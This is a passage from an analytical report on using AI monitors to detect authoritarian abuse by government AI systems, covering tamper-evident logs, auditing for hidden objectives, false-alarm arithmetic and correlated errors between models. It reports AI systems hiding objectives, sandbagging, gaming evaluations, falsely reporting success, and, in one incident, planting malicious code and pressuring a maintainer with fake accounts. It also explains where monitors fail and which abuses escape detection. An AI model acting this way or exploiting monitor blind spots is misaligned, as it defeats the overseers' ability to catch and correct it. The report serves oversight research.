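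The operator can still rewrite anything logged since the last outside copy, or write a false entry in the first place. *Agent Flight Recorder* assumes an attacker who takes over the machine at some point, and it protects only the entries written before then. A government that abuses its own system has controlled the machine from the first day, so none of its entries would be protected.

### Actions that nobody recorded

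In the last row of the toy example, Tuesday's forty notices never entered the log. The audit office received the number 93 on Wednesday and the log still ends in 93, so every check succeeds. The chain proves that nobody has changed the record since the office got its copy, but not that the record is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

Zhao shows that better cryptography cannot reveal actions left out of a log. In a given week, an agent might send 21 approved notices, or it might send the same 21 plus 40 unapproved ones that it doesn't log. If the log is the same in both cases, an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both, and an assurance that all was well would be wrong in the second. Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own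 software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

If every notice has to pass through a mail system that other people run, the monitor can compare that system's records with the agent's log, looking for notices that were logged but never mailed and for notices that went out without a log entry. The comparison can still be inconclusive. In Zhao's worked example, a mail gateway shows four emails and the agent's log shows three, but a person may have sent the fourth from the same account.

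Parties outside the ministry can confirm some government actions. Banks record payments, courts record warrants, and the forty charities know that they received audit notices. Independent confirmation is harder to find for actions that stay inside the ministry, such as reading an opponent's tax file. The database may keep an access log, but the same ministry probably runs it. No second record can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path, such as a query to an unregistered system on an official's laptop.

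An incomplete log is more useful for exposing abuse than for ruling it out. If the register of approvals is complete, one authenticated audit missing from it can disprove a ministry's claim that every audit was approved. Confirming the claim requires independent records that would have revealed any violation. So if the monitor raises no flag, the holder should not conclude that no abuse occurred unless it also knows the log is complete. Zhao proposes that auditors call such cases undecidable and name the missing record. A monitor could do the same, and also flag a lost log as a problem in itself.

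### Written reasoning as evidence

In the charity case, the system's written reasoning mentioned voter registration drives and lawsuits, which pointed to the motive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, NGOs and universities about how long this kind of evidence will last. The resulting report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. In an online summary, Taylor calls written reasoning the most informative signal available today and says it is under significant pressure.

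UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. But they depend on features that future models may lack, above all reasoning in text that people can read. The report's experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in internal states will replace today's. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and UK AISI warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the relevant properties.

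Evaluation gaming occurs when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. As an example, Taylor cites the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a bigger problem for staged tests than for a monitor, which reads records of real work. However, a governing AI would presumably know that a monitor reads everything it does, so its written reasoning might always be guarded.

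Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the AI's reasoning from their log design because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and developers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. These are fair reasons in a commercial dispute, where the question is usually which command ran. But a monitor looking for political targeting would lose its best source of leads without the reasoning. Governments buy enough AI to insist on contracts that let them log it.

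Even then, the model's written reasoning is more useful as a lead than as proof. An incriminating passage is a reason to look more closely at what the system did and who instructed it, but an innocent one should count for little, because a model may not write down everything that influenced its decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that the reasons for an AI's decision exist, if anywhere, in internal activity that people cannot yet interpret. It notes that human officials pose much the same problem, since their written explanations may also be justifications after the fact. If the model's reasoning were no longer available, a monitor could still read its actions. Taylor's summary describes this as a minimum level of oversight that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating, which would not be true of forty defensible audit notices.

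### The search for a planted objective

A log shows what a system did, but a holder may also want to know what it is disposed to do. A system with a secret loyalty, for example, might act on it only in a crisis. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model. They first taught the model about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

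*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts that four teams investigated the model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the teams that succeeded had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The team that failed could only send the model questions, which is all most outside auditors can do. One team's failure is weak evidence, so the later work matters.

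Anthropic had AI auditors play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single auditor won 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic used the game while developing the auditors, so these rates may overstate the auditors' ability.

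Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, a model with public weights, but did not repeat the contest between teams. Two ways of questioning that had exposed the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples almost never worked on the new one. But the researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the invented flaws. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a small add-on, trained with access to the model's internal states, that identified the specific flaw a Llama-based version was exploiting. An outsider could not have attached this add-on without the model's weights.

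*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is evidence that auditors can sometimes find hidden behaviour without a model's weights. The researchers planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 models, and gave an AI investigator different tools. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had a second model generate many varied prompts and needed no access to the models' internals. Tools that read the internals did worse overall. The best tool lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had the stronger training against confessing. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, auditors looking for models that hid their abilities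 classified only two of five correctly, even when they could retrain them.

A monitor that reads logs has less access than the team that failed, because it cannot choose the questions. It sees only how the governing AI responded to the work it was given. If a disposition has not yet affected that work, the log will look ordinary. A holder that wants assurance about dispositions should at least have the right to question the exact version in use, and preferably have access to its weights and training data. The log can help by recording a fingerprint of the weights, so that auditors can check whether the model they examined is the one making decisions. This matters little for the deputy minister's list, because the instruction itself was abusive.

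### Secret work and private files

Outsiders are often barred from seeing the records that a monitor most needs. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, every institution now in a position to evaluate advanced models for the US government belongs to the executive branch, and the evaluations are classified. Staff with security clearances could read such records, as in the inspector general's office that Rozenshtein proposed. Forethought also proposes strengthening the Government Accountability Office so that it could audit AI in national security. But the US executive branch grants security clearances, so it could obstruct an audit by delaying them. A statute could set deadlines for clearances and guarantee a minimum number of cleared readers.

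An AI monitor could reduce the number of people who see secrets by running inside the classified network and sending out only its flags. But a flag about a secret operation is itself secret, and whoever receives it needs clearance to read it and a lawful way to respond.

Contracts under which the developer retains no data keep citizens' files and state secrets away from a private company, but they also remove a second record of the agency's requests, which the developer could easily keep because its servers process every one. The developer could instead keep a fingerprint of each request, which would reveal very little about its contents. Its invoices might also help, because providers charge by volume. If the log accounts for only four-fifths of the text that an agency paid to process, some of the work is missing from the log. An agency that runs the model on its own machines has neither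 check.

Privacy is a reason to limit the monitor as well as the operator. A complete log from the tax, benefits and police agencies would be a detailed file on nearly everyone, and a copy at the legislature would give thieves and future governments a second place to get it. Zhao proposes that the second record contain only the fields needed to settle the claim at issue. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so that an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand can read only those three. This suits a human following up a flag, but a monitor that screens everything needs all the keys. If the operator hands them out one by one, the operator decides what the monitor can see.

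*Liberty by Design* offers another answer, the memory-free audit. In *Rapid fire governance*, Fisher suggests that an AI could inspect how developers train their models and, if it found nothing wrong, keep no memory of what it read. Fisher wanted to protect trade secrets, but the idea also applies to government logs. An auditor that forgot every record in which it found nothing wrong would have much less to leak than a human inspector.

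A monitor that forgets each record after judging it would also miss abuse that is visible only across many records. Each of the 388 audits in the donor example cited a real discrepancy, so a monitor that judged the files one at a time would have cleared them all. Forgetting also makes the monitor's mistakes hard to find, because nobody can go back to the cases it wrongly passed. It would be better for the monitor to forget the details but keep running totals, while the operator stores the encrypted log and the holder keeps the log's fingerprints. Reviewers could then reopen a sample of cleared cases. Someone would still have to verify that the monitor really forgets the details.

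### Legal proposals for records

Forethought's proposal to treat AI logs as federal records would make it harder to delete them lawfully, because American agencies may not destroy federal records without the approval of the National Archives. Members of the public could also request logs that are not secret, and Forethought encourages civil society groups to do so. But the president appoints and can dismiss the head of the National Archives, and making a log a federal record does not by itself give a monitor access to it. The proposal also does not help with actions that nobody logged. Keeping logs for a long time conflicts with privacy too. *aiAuthZ* describes a partial solution, which is to erase the encrypted contents of old entries and keep the fingerprints and decisions. A later reviewer can still check the chain but can no longer see why the system decided as it did.

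Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically. Under a July 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Zhao objects that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. An operator could comply with a log that it alone writes.

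Caputo focuses mainly on the system behind the decisions, and would require a Model and System Dossier whenever an American agency adopts a new AI system for making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would describe the system's role, data, measured performance and successive versions, along with attempts to make it fail and the plan for monitoring it. A separate "material-model-change trigger" would identify updates that in effect amend the rule the system applies, and the agency would have to put those updates through a new legal process. For example, if an updated model began to deny twice as many benefit claims under the same written criteria, the agency could not treat the update as routine maintenance.

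With a dossier, a monitor could look up what version 4.2 was supposed to do and check whether the AI's conduct changed after an update. Caputo also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI properly, which would give agencies a reason to keep good records. The proposal fits the charity case less well, because choosing whom to investigate is arguably neither making a rule nor deciding a case. The agency would also write the dossier itself, and Caputo acknowledges that agencies already control most of the records that congressional oversight depends on.

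In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would add the legal basis for each action to the log. They note that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not under what legal authority it acted or who answers for it. Their architecture would register each AI system and tie it to an identified legal person. Software would check each act as it happened against the law then in force and the machine-readable legal instruments governing the system. In the charity case, the entry for the forty notices might then have named the responsible official and the power that official relied on, which would give a monitor something specific to test.

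A false claim of authority could still pass the software's check if the ministry wrote the instrument, and a repressive law would pass without any false claim. Blycha and colleagues want the registry to be independent, which is harder to arrange when the government both keeps the registry and uses the agents. They list the registry's governance, a formal account of possible attacks, and real-world testing among their open questions.

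## How well a monitor could screen millions of actions

Even with a complete and genuine log, the monitor has to find any authoritarian actions among a government's daily actions, almost all of which are ordinary. Three rates describe this problem. The detection rate is the share of authoritarian actions that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all actions that are authoritarian, and improving the monitor does not change it.

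### Why most flags would be false

Suppose a government's AI systems take 10 million actions a day, and 10 of them are authoritarian abuses. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 9 of the abuses each day, along with about 10,000 other actions. An auditor who checked flagged actions at random would find a real abuse about once in 1,100 tries.

A better detection rate would hardly help, since catching all ten abuses would add only one true flag. Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more. For half the flags to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only 9 of the 9,999,990 acceptable actions. That is a false alarm rate of about 9 in 10 million, some 1,100 times lower than 0.1%. In general, half the flags are true when the false alarm rate equals b × d / (1 − b), where b is the base rate (here 0.000001) and d is the detection rate (here 0.9).

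The base rate in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the government committed 10,000 abuses a day, the same monitor would raise 9,000 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Its flags would therefore be most reliable during an open crackdown, which people would notice anyway, and least reliable when a government was trying out its first few abuses.

### Shrinking the pile

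The monitor can score each flag for severity so that auditors read only the most severe. If they read 200 a day and six of the nine true flags rank among those 200, then 3% of the flags they read are true, over thirty times the share in the unsorted pile. They would miss the other three true flags, probably because those looked minor. For example, a delay to a printing contract will rank below an arrest, though it may do more damage to an election.

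Auditors can also look for patterns over weeks instead of single acts. Suppose each official's account generates 1,000 actions a week, and an innocent account gets one false flag a week on average. An account that someone uses for 20 abuses in a week gets about 18 more. If auditors examine only accounts with ten or more flags in a week, an innocent account will reach ten flags by chance about once in nine million account-weeks. With 70,000 accounts, that is about one wrongly suspected account every two and a half years.

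That figure is too optimistic because it assumes that false alarms occur at random. An office that investigates charity fraud may trigger false alarms every week. Patterns also take time to form, and the election may be over by then. The method misses one-off acts, such as the detention of a single legislator, and campaigns that officials spread thinly over many accounts.

Screening only high-risk functions would take fewer resources. If policing, tax enforcement, courts and election offices account for 2% of all actions but eight of the ten daily abuses, the monitor raises about 7 true flags and 200 false ones a day. It misses all abuse in other functions, including any that the operator deliberately moves there. Someone also has to decide what counts as high-risk, and agencies readily exclude their own systems, as the American inventory shows. A sensible holder would probably send anything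 on the forbidden-acts list straight to a person, whatever its score, and use patterns for the rest.

Anthropic has tried large-scale triage on its own records. In 2026 it found that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

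So an AI can sift through hundreds of millions of records. But Anthropic's first stage could look for concrete markers such as IP addresses, and an abusive tax audit has no equivalent marker. The screening could also have missed incidents in the 98% of transcripts that the first stage set aside.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers some of the closest evidence on a monitor in daily use. In its auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those the user would not want. Anthropic cites an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction. According to gu-log (2026), which relays Anthropic's figures, the first stage of review wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. The full system wrongly blocked only 0.4%, but it missed 17% of harmful actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage. The estimate of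 misses comes from just 52 real examples.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure tested, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. The comparison was with an average user clicking through permission prompts, which is a weak standard for an audit office. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much harder test, using server-maintenance tasks that varied in ambiguity and risk. In 253 actions, auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 19.8% of the rest. Some of the misses occurred because 93 actions never reached the last tier of review, but auto mode also missed 70% of the bad actions that did reach it. An error rate measured on one mix of cases may be of little use for predicting the rate on another.

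*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 4,897 actions taken by hacking agents that companies might hire to probe their own security. Professional penetration testers had labelled 7.7% of the actions as outside the scope the client allowed. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Agreement among the human experts corresponds to 0.78. If the judge caught 66% of violations and 66% of its flags were right, it would wrongly flag about 2.8% of permitted actions. In the government example, that means 280,000 false flags a day.

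When the judge was given only a general policy and not the client's request, it caught almost nothing, because whether a command is a violation can depend on its target. This is another reason for the log to record who ordered what. Monitoring a government is harder, though, because an official's instruction may itself be the abuse, whereas in *ScopeJudge* the client's request defines what is permissible.

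Reviewers can judge whole records well when the answer is clear. *ScopeBench* (2026) compared a judge with five human experts on 100 records of hacking agents. The experts were unanimous on 68, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those, including all 57 violations. Its false alarm rate on the full set was 35%, but eight of its nine false alarms were on records that one or two experts had also flagged. People found those cases hard too, and a holder should expect the same with hard cases of government conduct.

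Several studies suggest that reviewers are worst at the tasks that matter most for catching gradual abuse. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with human labels on 200 records of coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether an agent had read a forbidden file, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five AI models could spot agents that wrongly reported success. It measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. On one benchmark no judge exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification, while guessing would score 50%. A governing AI that wrongly reported having applied a rule might be just as hard to catch.

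A monitor also needs somewhere to report the problems it notices. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes coffee orders in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic quality gate caught none. Across 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the gate wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or shopping carts. Its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice, and the gate did not read those scores. This is one company's coffee agent, but a governing AI's monitor could misfile selective audits in the same way if its form listed only election fraud and unlawful arrest.

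Small tests can also mislead about how well a monitor detects faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only that reply and the customer's request could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the records with these faults, but it flagged clean records at the same rate. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those types and flagged none of 100 clean records.

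Even that perfect score is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 3.6%. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor raises no false flags in n acceptable cases, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below 9 in 10 million, it would have to review about 3.3 million acceptable actions without a false flag.

| Reviewer | Misses | False alarm rate | False flags in 10 million acceptable cases |
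|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, figures relayed by gu-log | 17% of 52 | 0.4% | 40,000 |
| Auto mode, stress test in BestHub | 81% | 19.8% | 1,980,000 |
| *ScopeBench*, whole records | none of the 57 violations on which all experts agreed | 35% | 3,500,000 |
| Mohammadi, checking each step | none of the four fault types | 0 of 100, but possibly up to 3.6% | 0 to 360,000 |

A monitor would presumably do better on routine permit renewals than the last column suggests, because most of these tests used difficult or artificial cases. Two of the rows also count whole records instead of single actions. But the gap between 40,000 false flags and the 9 the example allows is so wide that a holder would still need triage.

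None of these studies covers authoritarian conduct or tests whether an AI can judge if an official acted lawfully. OpenAI's o3 earned law exam grades that show legal knowledge, but an exam supplies the relevant facts. A better test would hide a few hundred staged abuses among several million real government entries. Reviewers who did not know which abuses were staged would then check every entry the AI flagged. They could count false alarms by reading only those entries, and the staged abuses would reveal misses that could otherwise be found only by reading every entry.

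### Judging an act and committing it

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute offers some support for using a separate reader. In a July 2026 security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

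With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 such edits. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked separately. The experiments covered only simulated hacking tasks, and the size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded. Still, a monitor has no task to finish, so it is always in the position of a model that is asked separately.

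A monitor can lose that advantage if it reads the governing AI's reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed a similar Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. Caldwell and colleagues withheld the agent's reasoning from most of their judges for this reason. A monitor could also judge the actions before reading the reasoning. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagree about whether watching actions alone will be enough to prevent harm.

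### When the governing AI is more capable

Fisher would give Congress as much computing power as the executive, but an audit office may in practice have to run an older or cheaper model than the one it reads. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much such a gap matters by having AI models play games against each other. One player, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini. Each model receives two Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use, one for its skill as a Guard and one for its skill as a Houdini. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

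P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same score as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. These scores are specific to each game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with a separate Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once further ability no longer helps. A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore become a larger or smaller gap in a game.

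| Game | What the Guard must do | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side in an argument between two AIs | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

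A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the Debate figure is much less impressive than it looks. The table gives the estimated success of the best chain of overseers, not of one weak model watching one strong one. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every check does, so two checks that each succeed 60% of the time give a chain that succeeds 36% of the time.

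Reading government logs is easier than these games in some ways and harder in others. In every game the Houdini is instructed to win, whereas a governing AI that carries out a minister's order may not try to hide it. An audit office can also take a week over a case and call witnesses. However, the Guards did not have to find ten bad cases among ten million. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and each sat in a single program, while a real abuse may be spread across several agencies. The results in the table are therefore not the odds for a legislature's monitor, but they are a good reason not to assume that an outdated model will be good enough.

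The humans behind the monitor may not make up for its weakness. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that checks on power that normally fail separately will fail together once the overseers can no longer understand the system. For example, a central bank can be opaque about its reasoning and still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. Those checks work because legislators, with help from economists, can judge the bank's performance independently. Otherwise, they could not assess its explanations or know when to dismiss anyone.

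The same could happen with a monitor, a human auditor and a court. If each missed one abuse in ten and their failures were unrelated, only one in a thousand would get past all three, but if they all failed on the same cases, because nobody could follow how the governing AI chose its targets, one in ten still would. Rost is writing about a superintelligent authority, and accepts that several such systems checking one another might change the result. The argument applies only partly to present systems. Anyone can understand a cancelled election, but a method for selecting audits that uses thousands of variables might already be too complex for all three to follow.

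### Where checking is easier than acting

A less capable monitor can still succeed where checking an action takes less skill than choosing it. A governing AI might search millions of records to find forty charities whose audits would hurt the opposition. A monitor only has to look up the charities' income and filing dates to check whether they met the agency's published criteria. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points to many examples of small, specialised AI checkers improving the work of a much larger model. In *ScopeJudge*, the best judge was an open-weight model that cost about a third as much per action as the best proprietary one.

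The advantage is largest for facts that the log records directly. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared an AI judge with people on 128 records of agents using a phone. The judge made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or swiped, but got 13% to 16% of questions about meaning wrong, such as whether a summary was correct. For a monitor, the easy questions would include whether a warrant existed before a search and whether the system disobeyed a court order. It would be much harder to decide whether a lawful reason was the real one, or whether a hundred defensible decisions add up to an attack on the courts, so an official who knew the monitor's limits would choose misconduct of that kind.

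In principle, a monitor is more likely to catch abuse that is repeated. If it catches only 10% of abusive acts but its misses are independent, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one in a series of 20. But if the 20 acts are copies of one another, the monitor will probably miss all of them for the same reason.

A legislature can make more of the governing AI's work easy to check. It could require every audit notice to cite a published criterion and the record that satisfies it, and to list the other taxpayers who met the same criterion that day. The operator would then have to show that each choice was proper, and a monitor far weaker than the governing AI could flag any notice with a missing or false citation.

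## Whether a different developer makes the monitor independent

The fourth premise is that the monitor does not tend to be wrong on the same cases as the governing AI. A legislature that distrusts the executive's AI would naturally buy its monitor from another company, but doing so does not guarantee that the premise holds.

A monitor can be independent of the AI it watches in at least four ways: the two models may have different developers, learn from different data by different methods, make different errors, or be controlled by different bodies, so that nobody can retrain or switch off both. Any of these can hold without the others. Competitors may train on much the same web pages, and models with different training may still misread the same ambiguous statute. An audit office could also run a copy of the tax agency's model on its own machines and refuse all updates, which would give it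 full control of a monitor with the same blind spots as the system it watches.

Separate control protects against tampering. To catch honest mistakes, the holder needs a monitor that makes different errors from the governing AI. Using a different developer or different training data is only a way to get such a monitor.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose an audit office runs two monitors, and each errs with probability p. If their errors are unrelated, both err on the same case with probability p². If the errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the two always err together, the probability is

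P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The second term is how much more often the monitors err together than they would by chance. It is at most p(1 − p), because they cannot err together more often than either one errs.

In the earlier example, a government takes 10 million actions a day, ten of them abuses, and a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% raises about 10,000 false flags a day. If the office acts only when two such monitors agree, and their errors are independent, about 10 false flags remain. Both monitors would flag about eight of the ten abuses, so nearly half of the shared flags would be true. But if their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, about 1,010 false flags remain, and fewer than 1% of the shared flags are true.

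Misses work the same way. If each monitor misses 10% of abuses, both miss 1% when their errors are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. The office can also choose to act when either monitor raises a flag, which reverses the trade-off:

| Rule | False flags a day, independent | False flags a day, ρ = 0.1 | Abuses missed, independent | Abuses missed, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
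| Both must flag | 10 | 1,010 | 19% | 14.5% |
| Either may flag | 19,990 | 18,990 | 1% | 5.5% |

If both monitors must flag a case, a mistake by either one can hide an abuse. An office could accept a flag from either monitor for the forbidden-acts list, where there should be few cases to check, and require flags from both for routine audits and permits.

Keeping false flags below 20 a day under the "both" rule would require a correlation below about 0.001. Telling a correlation that small from zero would take roughly ten million actions, because the test would have to distinguish two joint false alarms per million actions from one. Long before language models, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the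 required failure rates are extremely low.

The same formula applies to the monitor and the governing AI. Suppose each would misjudge 10% of unlawful orders as lawful (p = 0.1), and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5. The monitor would then miss p + ρ(1 − p), or 55%, of the orders that the governing AI misjudged. A monitor that caught 90% of abuses in a general test would therefore catch only 45% of those that the governing AI committed by mistake.

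Using a different developer for the monitor matters less when the governing AI can tell that an order is unlawful and obeys anyway. In the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, models often continued attacks that they called harmful when asked about them separately. Even a copy of the governing AI might report such an abuse.

### How alike current models are

The most direct study of this problem is by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measure how alike two models are with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

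CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Models assign a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the original pair. If the original models give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has k options, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

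For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA score is about 0.42. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models, and a higher score means they make more of the same mistakes. Unlike some older measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This makes no difference for a monitor that only decides whether to flag an action, because it can be wrong in only one way.

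Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on the work of 39 models. The models answered 8,707 hard questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and, with a metric called CAPA, its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

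Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice questions (41% against 51%). The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged.

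The study also compared 130 models on two sets of questions. It sorted them into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, and an alternative design called Mamba did not seem to make models much more diverse. The similarity scores cover only multiple-choice questions, and the study does not establish that similarity causes the judges' leniency.

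It also reports that when a small model labelled training examples for a larger one, the larger model improved more if the two had different strengths. A weaker monitor, such as an audit office's cheaper model, may therefore know some things that the governing AI does not.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, estimated how much the developer matters. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer was associated with only 2 extra percentage points of agreement on the first leaderboard and about 7 on the second, so most of the overlap remained when the developers differed. More accurate models shared more errors, as Goel and colleagues also found.

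Kim and colleagues also show that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own developer. It underrates models more accurate than itself because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions that it would have got wrong. An outdated monitor could likewise flag lawful decisions that it is not capable enough to assess.

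Newer models from different developers still make many of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 on choosing the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different developers shared about as many errors as three models from Google did. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, which is closer to a monitor's work, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

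If a correlation of 0.56 applied to false alarms on government logs, requiring two monitors to agree would reduce 10,000 false flags a day to about 5,600, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. But nobody has measured the correlation on government logs. Part of the 0.56 could also come from errors in the answer key, since every good judge appears to err when the key is wrong.

### How widely cheating rates differ

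Models can share blind spots and still behave very differently. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that, among other things, measures how often AI agents exploit a loophole instead of doing their task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

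A model's developer is some guide to how often it cheats, since OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. But models from one developer can perform well on one test and badly on another. Google also made the two models that best resisted instructions hidden in the material they read. A holder would therefore have to test the exact version it planned to use for each kind of failure, and test again after updates. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, explains that models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check whether or not they did the work. A monitor trained to produce reports that graders like could learn something similar.

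These rates do not show whether the models cheat in the same scenarios. A model that cheats in 4% of runs may do so only in scenarios where a model that cheats in 60% of runs also cheats. A holder would need the results for each scenario, not just the totals, to learn whether the models' cheating is correlated.

### Whether AI judges favour their own work

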